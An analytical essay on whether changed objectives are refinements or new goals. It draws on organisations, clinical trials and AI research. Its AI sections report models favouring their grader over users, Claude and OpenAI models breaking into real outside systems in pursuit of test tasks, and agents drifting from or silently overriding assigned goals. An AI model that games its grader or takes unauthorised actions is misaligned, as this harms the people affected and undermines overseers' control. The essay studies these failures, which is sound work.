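*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July 2026 by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader or its users and developers. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

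This suggests a possibility that the old dispute left out. A model that follows its grader's intentions, however skillfully it interprets them, is following neither what the user wrote nor what the user meant. Better understanding wouldn't fix this and might make it worse, because a model has to understand what its grader wants in order to provide it.

The run included no safety training, which might have counteracted what reinforcement learning did to o3. The experiment also followed only one model through one run, and the researchers had to implant the conflicting beliefs. A released model might behave differently. Still, the preference for the grader grew as training went on, and that trend is hard to dismiss as an oddity of the starting model.

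In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that if developers make training more varied without using more computing power, they favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

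Training an AI system in many environments weakens tricks that work in only one of them, but it doesn't weaken a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and then doing it. Suppose developers have 10,000 rounds of training. If they use them all in one environment, a trick that works only there gets 10,000 rounds of reinforcement. If they spread them evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick gets only ten. The general habit works in every environment, so it still gets all 10,000.

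Developers usually vary the training environments to prevent tricks that work in only a few of them, and variety should prevent those. But doing what the user meant also works across environments, so variety alone doesn't explain why training would favor reward-seeking instead. The explanation has to come from tasks where the grader's score differs from the user's judgment.

A toy model shows how much those tasks could matter. In each round, training multiplies each strategy's share by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Reward-seeking starts with a 1% share and always earns 1. Serving the user earns 1 when the grader agrees with the user and 0 when it doesn't.

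| Tasks on which grader and user disagree | Reward-seeking after 100 rounds | Reward-seeking after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 3% | 61% |
| 5% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

Real training is far messier. A model may never discover reward-seeking as a distinct strategy, and other training may penalise it. But if anything like this selection occurs, better graders mostly delay reward-seeking, because a long enough run can amplify even a small disagreement between the grader and the intended objective. This account also fits the direction of the o3 result, though that is a weak test of it.

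Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this because they come from training designed to teach good behaviour, whereas Højmark and colleagues studied training for reward with the safety training left out. Developers of released models use both kinds. Which kind has more influence on a model's behaviour probably depends on how much of each the model gets and in what order, but neither study was designed to test that.

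### Reckless pursuit of a test

In 2026, several models did serious harm while working on tasks, and the people who set those tasks plainly did not want it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

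Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It did so even though the behaviour could look like a mistake of fact, since a model that sincerely believed its targets were simulated would have been doing what the testers meant. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Its slightly earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributes the year's incidents to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

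Motivated reasoning doesn't fit either side of the old dispute very well. Bensinger's genie understands the situation and doesn't care, whereas a model that explains away signs that a system is real has let its task influence its beliefs. Loosemore was right that such an agent is reasoning badly, but the models' bad reasoning about one inconvenient fact didn't make them incompetent at everything else, and they didn't redesign themselves to be safe.

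Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic found the first three in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of test and training, and found no other case as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because a model can't break into a real system it can't reach, and the first stage of the scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts.

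OpenAI's new Spec includes a rule for situations like this. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, or someone calls it one. Under this rule, a model doesn't have to work out whether it is being tested before deciding how careful to be. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects can be just as real.

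In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems to find the answers to a test. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, compare the model to a genie that grants wishes literally. They describe an agent that is asked to save money on a phone plan and cancels the plan. They call the gap between what people say and what they mean the "Genie coefficient", and complain that dozens of benchmarks rate models on coding, reasoning and exams, but none rates whether a system does what its user meant.

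In the July incident, the model might have read its task too narrowly, or it might have understood what the testers wanted and pursued the score anyway, so "literal" may be the wrong description. Either would lead to the same break-in, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Clearer instructions or more context would help a model that misreads its task, but a model that pursues the score needs different training.

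Schneier and Raghavan want AI companies to compete on the new measure, as they do on other benchmarks. That would make the measure a target, so the benchmark would need cases that are kept out of training. In some of those cases, what the user wants would have to conflict with what the grader rewards, as in the work of Højmark and colleagues.

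## When an objective changes, is it a new goal or a better statement of the old one?

Anyone who treats a declared objective as evidence of a wider one has to interpret any change in it. Suppose Neth's university department stops rewarding papers and starts rewarding citations. Its members may have found a better description of the research they always wanted, or they may have stopped caring about good research and now want the department to climb the university rankings. The minutes of the meeting could be identical either way.

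### Four readings of a change

A change of objective can be a *refinement*, which states the same wider objective better, or a *replacement*, which comes from a change in the wider objective itself. It can also be a *new means* to the same end. Or it can come from *corruption or error*, when somebody changes the objective for their own advantage or by mistake, so that the new objective isn't what the people responsible want.

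| Reading | Why the department now counts citations | What this implies about counting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Members always wanted influential research, and citations track it better | It was a poor statement of the goal from the start |
| New means | Papers tracked influence well until new journals made publishing easy | It was right for its time |
| Replacement | A new head cares about rankings, which depend on citations | It suited a goal the department no longer has |
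| Corruption or error | A professor with few papers and many citations drafted the rule, and nobody read it closely | It is still what the members want |

How the department interprets the change affects what it should do next. Suppose that last year it refused to promote a lecturer with few papers and many citations. If the change is a refinement, that decision was a mistake by a standard the members already held, and they may owe the lecturer another review. If it is a replacement, the decision was right when they made it. If the professor slipped the rule through, the members should repeal it.

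A real change can be partly a new goal and partly a better statement of the old one. Members who vote for the same rule may have different reasons, and a goal replaced gradually over ten years can look like a series of small refinements.

### Some wider objective always fits

A natural way to settle the matter is to look for a wider objective that covers both A and B. If the department can point to one, the change looks like a refinement. The trouble is that one always exists. Let A(x) and B(x) be the scores that the two objectives give to any option x, and define a wider objective W like this:

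W(x) = A(x) in the old circumstances

W(x) = B(x) in the new circumstances

In the old circumstances, A ranked every option exactly as W did, so A was a perfect proxy for W. In the new circumstances, B is a perfect proxy for W. A department that had pursued W all along would have declared A and then B, as the real department did.

The same recipe works for any B. If the department had begun to reward staff for running marathons, W would be "papers until Tuesday, marathons from Wednesday". The recipe would work even if the members had abandoned everything they once cared about, so its success is no evidence that they didn't. Nelson Goodman used a similar construction against simple accounts of induction. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise.

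A vague objective can make a new goal look like a better statement of the old one, while still sounding respectable. "Excellence" could cover publishing papers, earning citations or even running marathons, so someone could switch from one to another and claim that the objective never changed. A goal such as "publish papers until Tuesday, then earn citations" would allow the same claim, but few people would take it seriously.

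A longer record doesn't help by itself. If the department later moves to a third objective, adding one more clause to W will cover it. The replacement reading can also fit any history, as a series of unrelated goals. Both readings are compatible with everything the department has done, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found that any reward can fit a person's behaviour. An observer has to ask how strongly each reading would have led them to expect this change rather than another.

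### What makes a wider objective informative

Suppose the department could have made any of ten changes, and an observer starts out thinking that refinement and replacement are equally likely. If the members were replacing their goal, each of the ten changes had a probability of 0.1. Now somebody proposes a specific wider objective, influential research, which gave the switch to citations a probability of 0.5. By Bayes' rule,

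P(refinement | switch to citations) = (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.83

Somebody else proposes "excellence", which fits all ten changes equally well and so gives each a probability of 0.1. Both readings then give the switch the same probability, so the probability of refinement stays at 0.5.

The specific objective also left a probability of only 0.5 to share among the other nine changes, or about 0.06 each. If the department had made one of those changes instead, the probability of refinement would have fallen to about 0.36. No change could have lowered that probability under the objective "excellence".

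An objective devised after the switch to fit it, such as "papers first, then citations", doesn't make refinement more probable. The switch has a probability of 1 under that objective, which would raise the probability of refinement to 0.91 if the objective had started with all of the 0.5 that the observer gave to refinement. But before the switch there were ten such objectives, one for each possible change, and nobody had a reason to favour any of them. Each should therefore have started with a tenth of that 0.5, which is 0.05. The switch rules out the nine that named other changes. The remaining one contributes 0.05 × 1 and replacement contributes 0.5 × 0.1, which is the same amount, so the probability of refinement is still 0.5.

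These figures assume that replacement makes all ten changes equally likely, and it rarely would. A department that had given up on good research in favour of rankings would be quite likely to switch to citations too. If replacement also gave the switch a probability of 0.5, then even the specific wider objective would leave the observer at 0.5. A wider objective has to predict the change better than its most plausible rival does.

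### Four tests

A new objective is more likely to be a better statement of the old one if someone stated the wider objective before the change, because that statement can't have been tailored to fit it. The statement has to be specific, and there should be only one, since a department with ten different mission statements can pick whichever one fits. The lack of an earlier statement is weaker evidence that the goal is new, because people don't write down everything they want.

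**Does the wider objective predict the next change?** An objective worked out only after the first change can be fairly tested on the second. Suppose the second change again has a probability of 0.5 under the wider objective and 0.1 if the old goal was replaced. An observer who gave the wider objective a probability of 0.5 moves to 0.83, and one already at 0.83 moves to 0.96.

**Does it explain why people chose A?** If B states the wider objective better, A should at least have been a sensible first attempt. For example, a department that wanted influential research but had no citation database might well count papers. Ratner and colleagues make a similar inference when they treat separately written rewards as evidence of one true reward. Both inferences have the same weakness, because several possible objectives may explain the choice equally well.

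**What happens when A and B conflict?** A lecturer with many papers and many citations does well under either rule, so promoting that person doesn't show which rule the members are following. The useful cases are those where the rules disagree, such as last year's lecturer, who had few papers and many citations. If the members were refining an old goal, they should be able to recognise some of their earlier decisions as mistakes, but they have no reason to if they have replaced it. If they go on promoting people with long lists of uncited papers, the new wording hasn't changed the objective they act on.

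### The polio foundation that turned to birth defects

*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) tells the story of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in January 1938 to fight polio. In 1955, after a large trial, scientists announced that a vaccine developed with the foundation's money was safe and effective, and the foundation had to decide what to do next. Its president, Basil O'Connor, had expected this problem since 1951. He felt like the head of General Motors learning that the company's car was about to become obsolete, and he invited a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying".

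Two research groups surveyed the public and the foundation's volunteers. Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for a new programme and identified 16 neglected problems, including alcoholism and juvenile delinquency. The shortlist was geriatrics, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would keep working on polio and add arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system.

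Sociologists call this *goal succession*. According to *Voluntary Associations*, an encyclopedia article, the sociologist Peter Blau observed that organisations which achieve their goals tend to adopt new ones, to motivate their members and justify their existence. The article contrasts this with *goal displacement*, in which members come to treat the organisation's procedures as ends in themselves. Another sociologist, David Sills, studied the polio foundation just before the vaccine succeeded, and predicted in 1957 that it would adapt well because its volunteers had already made it more than a single-purpose association. The foundation did survive. Blau's idea explains why an organisation looks for a new goal, but not whether a wider purpose connects that goal to the old one.

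In its own history, the March of Dimes, the foundation's successor, describes its work on birth defects as a continuation of its focus on disabilities and disorders of infancy and childhood, although a sentence later it calls the field "wholly new territory".

Nobody seems to have stated this wider objective at the start. The founding mission was to lead the fight against polio, and Eleanor Roosevelt wrote in a newspaper column (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1960) that the foundation had originally devoted itself exclusively to that disease. The wider objective also doesn't explain very well why the founders chose polio. Franklin Roosevelt caught polio as an adult and never walked unaided again, which explains the choice without any general concern for disabled children.

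It does a little better as a prediction. The leaders favored arthritis and birth defects partly because both could disable children, as polio had. They also expected to use the foundation's experience with rehabilitation, and its medical director thought a virus might cause arthritis. But a foundation devoted to childhood disability would hardly have put geriatrics on its shortlist. According to an interview in an oral history at Columbia University, when the vaccine's success became public in April 1955, O'Connor named mental health as the country's greatest problem and a possible next field.

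The leaders dropped geriatrics and mental illness for reasons that had little to do with children. They feared that the public would see geriatrics as welfare and that the local chapters would find it dull. They expected the stigma of mental illness to make fundraising hard, and nobody knew what volunteers could usefully do about it. The March of Dimes' history also gives the mission announced in 1958 as the prevention of birth defects. It leaves out arthritis, which the public then regarded as a disease of old age, and the omission makes the wider objective look more convincing.

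O'Connor had a different wider objective, which was for the foundation to be a "flexible force" that could meet new health problems as they arose. This covers polio, arthritis and birth defects, but it would have covered alcoholism just as well. It is a real example of the vague objective under which each of the ten changes has a probability of 0.1, and O'Connor announced it only after polio was nearly beaten.

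The strongest rival explanation is that the leaders wanted to keep a successful organisation going. O'Connor said it would be a "criminal disservice" to the public to close one with so much talent and popularity. One of Glasser's essential criteria was that the new problem should threaten people of every class and region, because that suited a charity that relied on small donations. This motive explains the choice of a cause rather like polio about as well as concern for disabled children does, and it also explains why the leaders considered geriatrics and mental health as seriously as they did.

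Polio and the new causes soon competed for money. Contributions peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and then fell for ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for treating polio patients. In a policy statement that year, the foundation insisted that its concept of serving patients with a disability had not changed (Disability History Museum, 1959). It described the change as one of policy only, meant to spread its resources over everyone in the expanded programme, with more emphasis on the early phases of disease. The foundation was thus claiming to have new means to the same goal. A year later O'Connor ended financial aid to polio patients, despite a pledge to continue it, and ordered the chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a research fund. The foundation was desperately short of money, so ending the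 aid doesn't prove that its leaders had stopped caring about those patients. But if their aim had always been to help disabled people, they would probably have cut something else first.

On balance, the 1958 change was more a new goal than a better statement of the old one. The foundation kept its chapters, small gifts and research programme, but used them for a new purpose.

Some of the March of Dimes' later changes look different. In 1964 it gave up its arthritis programme to a new national body and concentrated on birth defects. After its staff learned how much birth defects depend on the circumstances of pregnancy, it moved into prenatal care. Someone who knew in 1965 that the foundation wanted to prevent birth defects could have predicted that move, so prenatal care was a new means to a goal it had already declared. The foundation's present aims in *Our mission*, which include ending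 preventable deaths among mothers, would have been harder to predict.

The Drucker Institute's *Joe’s Journal* holds that an institution should disband once it has fulfilled its mission, and uses the March of Dimes as an example. If the new objective replaced the old one, this is a reasonable complaint on behalf of people who had given money to fight polio. But O'Connor announced the new programme at a press conference that radio, television and newsreels carried nationwide, so donors who wanted only to beat polio could stop giving, and a great many did.

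*Voluntary Associations* also compares four organisations whose circumstances changed before they had reached their goals. The American National Red Cross set out to relieve suffering in wars and other calamities and later added public health work and a blood donor programme. Its stated purpose was broad from the start, and blood donation fits it well. The Townsend Organization campaigned for national old-age pensions during the Depression. When the Depression ended, it turned to recreation for the aged and supported itself by retail sales, which nobody could have predicted from its interest in pensions. The article counts the Red Cross as a success and the Townsend Organization as a failure based on how well they adapted, but an organisation can adapt well while abandoning its original purpose.

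### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Clinical trials have an unusually clear record of their original objectives. Researchers use a public registry to list the outcomes they plan to measure, usually one or two primary outcomes and a longer set of secondary ones. If they report different outcomes in the published paper without disclosing the change, critics call it *outcome switching*.

The obvious wider objective is to find out whether the treatment helps patients, and almost any outcome a trial measures could serve it. But researchers who choose an outcome after seeing the results can pick one that looks good by chance. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one outcome. If a trial measures twenty independent outcomes, the drug's chance of looking effective on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

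*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the pre-trial protocol or, if it couldn't find one, with the registry entry. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 prespecified primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

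These figures include all undeclared changes, whether or not they were dishonest. Under CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting trials, researchers may change an outcome after the trial begins if they report the change and give reasons. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted every declared change as correct, without judging the reasons. They also added two outcomes to the original plan for their own study and explained why in the paper.

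They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. In a second *COMPare* paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyse the replies from 20 of the research teams. Only eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. Several others defended themselves by appealing to something broader than the registered outcomes.

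One team left out two registered outcomes and added four new ones without saying so. It defended the article as consistent with the "scientific and clinical intent" of the trial. That may be true, but a trial's intent is so vague that four different new outcomes would have fitted it just as well.

Another team had registered heart attacks of any kind and heart attacks involving the treated blood vessel, then also reported those that didn't involve it. The team argued that the registered outcomes "necessarily" implied this one. This defence is more specific, since anyone with the data for the first two outcomes also has the data for the third. But registration is meant to settle in advance which outcomes will appear in the paper, and the implication doesn't settle this because researchers can calculate many outcomes from the same data.

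The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who ran a trial of blood-pressure drugs, had a better argument. They said they had listed all their reported outcomes before they knew which patients had received which drug. If so, they couldn't have chosen an outcome because the drug did well on it, which is strong evidence against corruption. Goldacre and colleagues reply that under CONSORT, researchers should report changes from the plan as it stood when the trial started, and that this trial had several conflicting sets of outcomes on record from about the same time. Earlier statements are a much weaker test when researchers can choose among them later.

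In one case the change looks like a refinement. A team had registered length of hospital stay as an outcome, but reported survivors' length of stay separately from the number of days to death. The team explained that a higher death rate in one group would otherwise distort the comparison. Suppose survivors stay for ten days and the other patients die on day three. With 10% mortality the average stay is 9.3 days, and with 40% it is 7.2, so the deadlier treatment appears to get people home sooner. The wider objective explains both why the team first chose length of stay and why it was right to split it. But the paper didn't mention the change, so readers couldn't judge the reason for it.

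The editors of the *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a similar point, writing that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues agree that researchers may change their minds, but ask them to report the original outcomes and label the new ones. Readers can then apply the conflict test themselves by checking whether the treatment looks as good on the old outcome as on the new one. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* objected that there wasn't room to print every outcome, but the papers included many extra outcomes, which weakens this objection.

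A reader usually can't tell from a single paper why the outcomes changed, but the pattern across many trials offers evidence. Researchers who were only refining their outcomes would have no reason to favour statistically significant results. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of eight studies on this question, in which switching favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought even this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see every outcome the researchers had measured. So some of the switching is very likely corruption, intended or not, though this doesn't show which trials were affected.

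### How a company's goals changed

Most organisations don't keep a record of their goals, and may not know what they are until somebody asks. Münch, Fagerholm and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of GQM+Strategies on Organizational Alignment*, followed the goals of a division of Elektrobit, which makes specialised wireless devices. GQM+Strategies is a method for arranging an organisation's goals in a grid. Managers link each goal to the strategies meant to achieve it, then to narrower goals at lower levels, and choose measures for each.

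The researchers and the company's representatives produced five versions of the grid. The paper gives two figures for the number of goals in the first version, 17 and 19.

| Version of the grid | Goals in total | Goals dropped from the previous version | Goals linked to another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 17 | 5 | 17 |
| 5 | 18 | 1 | 18 |

More than half of the original goals had gone by the second version. The company split the five that disappeared in the fourth version into twelve narrower goals, so it hadn't really dropped them. The study labels goals as new, revised, split, merged or discarded, which records what happened to the entries in the grid but not why. A manager who completely rewrites a goal might call it revised, or might discard it and add a new one. The count of replacements would differ even though the company wanted the same thing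 either way.

*Experiences and Insights from Applying GQM+Strategies in a Systems Product Development Organisation* (2013), a companion paper by the same researchers, describes how a wider goal emerged. The division first said it wanted predictability, accurate schedules and transparency. In the second workshop, its representatives discussed why and concluded that the main reason was to satisfy customers by delivering when promised. Customer satisfaction became the top goal, and predictability and transparency became ways to achieve it.

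This passes the test of explaining why the company chose its earlier goals, since a firm that wants to keep its delivery promises has an obvious reason to care about schedules. It does less well on prediction. The researchers remark that customer satisfaction is an implicit goal of every for-profit organisation, so it would have fitted almost any goals the managers had brought to the first workshop. Keeping delivery promises is more specific, and it would have looked wrong if the managers had started with, say, a goal of cutting the price.

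The links in the final grid can't show that the company's goals had served one purpose all along. The workshops were meant to find links, and the researchers drafted each new version before the company approved it. A group that sets out to connect 18 goals will usually manage it. Münch and colleagues treat the rise from two linked goals to 18 as a sign that the method aligned the company's goals, and it may well have done so.

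The grid may be more useful for judging later changes, because it separates goals from strategies and records the assumptions that connect them. One example in the companion paper is the assumption that customers will be more satisfied with a product if fewer defects slip through its acceptance test. Suppose a company records this assumption and later drops its target for defects. If its surveys have shown that customers hardly notice the defects, the company has found a new way to pursue the same goal. If it still believes that defects annoy customers and has no better way to please them, its managers probably now want something else.

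## How should a change of objective in an AI system be read?

A foundation or company chooses its own goals and may replace them, but an AI agent usually gets its goal from someone else. If the agent starts to pursue something different, the change can still be a better statement of the original goal, a new means to it, a new goal or a mistake, but people will also want to know who decided on it.

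### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual, unauthorised departure from its assigned objective. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it in a simulated stock market where a language model manages a portfolio quarter by quarter. The developer's standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, set the model's goal as either maximising profit or minimising emissions, and no share serves both goals. The model then comes under pressure from news items and stakeholder messages to pursue the other goal. Every model they tested drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software around it, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

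Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation on newer models, though developers have since replaced most of these too. At each step they calculated

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T

where A is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in shares that work against it, and T is the total budget. An agent with everything in the right shares scores 0, and one with everything in the wrong shares scores 1. If it has $75 of every $100 in the right shares and $25 in the wrong ones, it scores 0.25. The score depends only on the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can get back to 0.

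The agents had to maximise profit through 30 steps of pressure. All of them except GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, showed no drift or very little. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten steps from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently.

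The instruction to maximise profit was still in these models' system prompt, but the conversation now contained a long record of an agent doing something else. A new employee who found everyone ignoring the rulebook might conclude that the real rules were different. The models may have made a similar inference, or they may simply have continued the pattern. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns as the context got longer.

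Some of the drift came from the wording of the system prompt. Agents often put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. When the prompt stated that the budget included shares already held, GPT-5-mini went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently, while the other models changed little. Menon and colleagues suggest that an agent may be unsure what the goal requires, or may choose the reading that suits preferences it already has. If the agent is unsure, clearer instructions are a refinement that should fix the problem.

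The other test environment is an emergency room, where the system prompt tells the agent to put insured patients first and the agent is under pressure to treat the sickest first. Drift is the share of pairs of patients whose order violates the system prompt. A queue of four has six pairs, so an agent that gets two of them wrong scores a third. An agent that sorts the queue by medical need can score very high, although many people would say that it understood what a hospital is for. The score measures departure from the declared objective, whether or not that objective was good. Even so, an agent that quietly reordered the queue would be replacing the hospital's judgement with its own when it could have objected openly.

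### Agents that keep a goal the user has dropped

An agent can also fail by keeping a goal after the user has changed it. Suppose a user asks for a program in Java, changes the language to Python, asks for no more than fifty lines and then withdraws the limit. An agent that delivers fifty cramped lines of Python has followed an instruction that no longer applies. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *intent drift* for cases where parts of a request that the user has replaced or withdrawn still affect the result.

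The researchers started with tasks that can mostly be graded automatically, such as coding, mathematics and database queries, and turned each into a conversation in which a simulated user adds, removes and replaces requirements. Each conversation ends at one of the original tasks, so the researchers knew exactly what the user finally wanted. They included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

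Eight recent models each attempted 125 tasks. They got between 58% and 64% fully right when they received the final task in a single message, but only between 18% and 26% in the conversations with the most changes. Long conversations are hard in themselves, so the researchers ran a control with the same number of turns, in which the user gave the final task at the start and then only confirmed it. On a scale that allows partial credit, the models scored 0.78 with a single message, 0.73 in the control and 0.47 in the conversation with changes. Most of the loss therefore came from the changes rather than the length.

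Two tools that shorten the conversation history made little difference, perhaps because a summary can preserve both the old requirement and the new one. Keeping an explicit list of the requirements in force and deleting conclusions that rested on old ones helped more, raising one model's score from 0.37 to 0.47 at medium difficulty. A perfectly accurate list raised the score only to 0.55, so the model still made mistakes even when it was given the user's current wishes.

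Keeping the same objective is therefore not always good. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited its system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, so an observer who had not seen the edit would have thought them stable.

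### Where refinement ends and drift begins

Most real changes are less clear-cut than a switch from profit to emissions. Agents have to break a goal into parts, some of which the user never mentioned. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that is fixing an authentication bug. The paper counts updating a related security library as refining the task, because the agent is still fixing the bug, but counts speeding up unrelated database queries as drift.

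Most programmers would probably agree about both cases, but only because they share an idea of how broad the task is. The verdicts change if somebody describes the same task more narrowly or more widely:

| How someone describes the task | Updating the security library | Speeding up unrelated queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the faulty line of code | Drift | Drift |
| Fix the login bug | Refinement | Drift |
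| Make the application work better | Refinement | Refinement |

"Make the application work better" is the broadest description of the objective, and under it almost nothing a hard-working agent did to the code would count as drift. "Excellence" was a similarly broad goal for the university department.

The same research group runs into this difficulty in its own examples. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a cooking assistant asked to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a particular brand of pan, so the assistant adds a skillet to the cart. They call this task drift because the assistant has moved from buying ingredients to buying equipment. The position paper describes a shopping agent that orders groceries and then an expensive blender, but it treats the goal as intact and the blender as one action that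 failed to serve it. An engineer could easily swap the two verdicts by describing the skillet as one bad purchase and the blender as the start of a shift to buying equipment.

In the framework paper, Siu and colleagues try to draw the line exactly with a function that takes the user's objective and everything the agent has done so far, and returns 1 if the actions serve the objective and 0 if they don't. They present the function as an ideal and admit that nobody has a reliable way to compute it. In practice, another language model might judge this, and it would have to decide how broadly to read the objective, just as the agent did.

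### Who may change the goal?

Siu and colleagues give authorisation more weight than the content of the change. An agent's governing objective may shift if a user or system with the right to direct the agent approves the change, but the agent has no authority to set goals for itself. They argue that no one can tell from an action's content alone whether it is legitimate. One of them went through all 45 tasks in two security benchmarks where planted text tells an agent to do something harmful, and for each task came up with an ordinary situation in which a real user might ask for the same thing. For example, a person might split $30,000 into transfers of under $10,000 to launder money, or to stay within a bank's daily limit while paying a deposit on a house.

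Menon and colleagues' results show that to read a change of objective, we need to know who asked for it. When the researchers changed the objective in the system prompt from profit to low emissions, the right response was to switch. In a separate test, they left the system prompt alone and had the user ask for low emissions. The developer's instructions conventionally outrank the user's, so the right response was to stay with profit. The GPT-5 models got both right. The standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both wrong, ignoring the developer's change and obeying the user's. The standard Gemini 2.5 Flash switched both times, so either test alone would have given a misleading picture of it.

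Authorisation leaves open what kind of change took place. Whether somebody approved a change and whether it serves the same goal are separate matters:

| | It serves the same goal | It serves a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody approved it | The developer explains that the budget includes shares already held | The developer replaces profit with emissions |
| Nobody approved it | The debugging agent updates the library without asking | The debugging agent turns to unrelated queries |

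Siu and colleagues would say that the original request covered the library. That reading may be sensible, but someone still has to decide how much a person authorises by asking for a bug fix.

Authorisation still works better than judging from the objective alone, because an agent in doubt can ask and get a specific answer before it acts. An agent that asked about every step would be useless, but it could ask only about steps that cost money or are hard to undo. For example, it could read a page about skillets without permission but ask before buying a skillet. Siu and colleagues also point out that when an agent widens its own task, a system can flag the change without blocking it.

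Asking is harder when events move quickly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that reorders military priorities as a situation develops. The system might be responding to new intelligence, as its commanders want, or it might have misread the commander's intent. The new list of priorities would be the same in both cases, and subordinate units would change their tasks to match. Richard and colleagues found no accepted criterion in current testing practice for telling the two cases apart. They also observe that the power to set priorities passes to such a system without anybody deciding that it should.

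A test team could at least run the system again without the new intelligence. If it makes the same change, the intelligence was not the reason. The team would need to repeat the test many times, because such systems vary from one run to the next. The test would also miss a system that responded to the intelligence but misunderstood what the commander wanted done about it.

### Would a capable agent want to keep its goal?

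An agent that can edit its own code could change its goal on its own. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would normally avoid this, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self is still working towards that goal. If he is right, a capable agent will accept only changes that serve its old goal, so any change it made deliberately would probably be a better way of pursuing the same goal.

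Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. Suppose it has ten games left. It would win eight if it kept its goal and none if it stopped caring about chess. What it does depends on how it values the future:

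| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then ("hedonistic") | 8 | 10 | Changes it |
| By its present goal, assuming that it will go on playing as it does now ("ignorant") | 8 | 8 | Either |
| By its present goal, foreseeing how the change will affect its play ("realistic") | 8 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent wants to change its goal to something trivial, and may then care only about surviving to enjoy the result. The ignorant agent has no such wish but could damage itself by accident, because it doesn't realise that changing itself will affect what it does later. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function.

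The proof considers one self-modification at a time. Suppose the realistic agent could turn itself into a version that would play worse, by its present goal, in some position it might actually reach. It foresees the worse play, so it scores the change below staying as it is. The next version is therefore as good as the present one by the original goal, and the same reasoning applies to each version after that. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that requires a definite gain before modifying itself will never do so. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement and show that, however the agent breaks ties, it will make only changes that do no harm.

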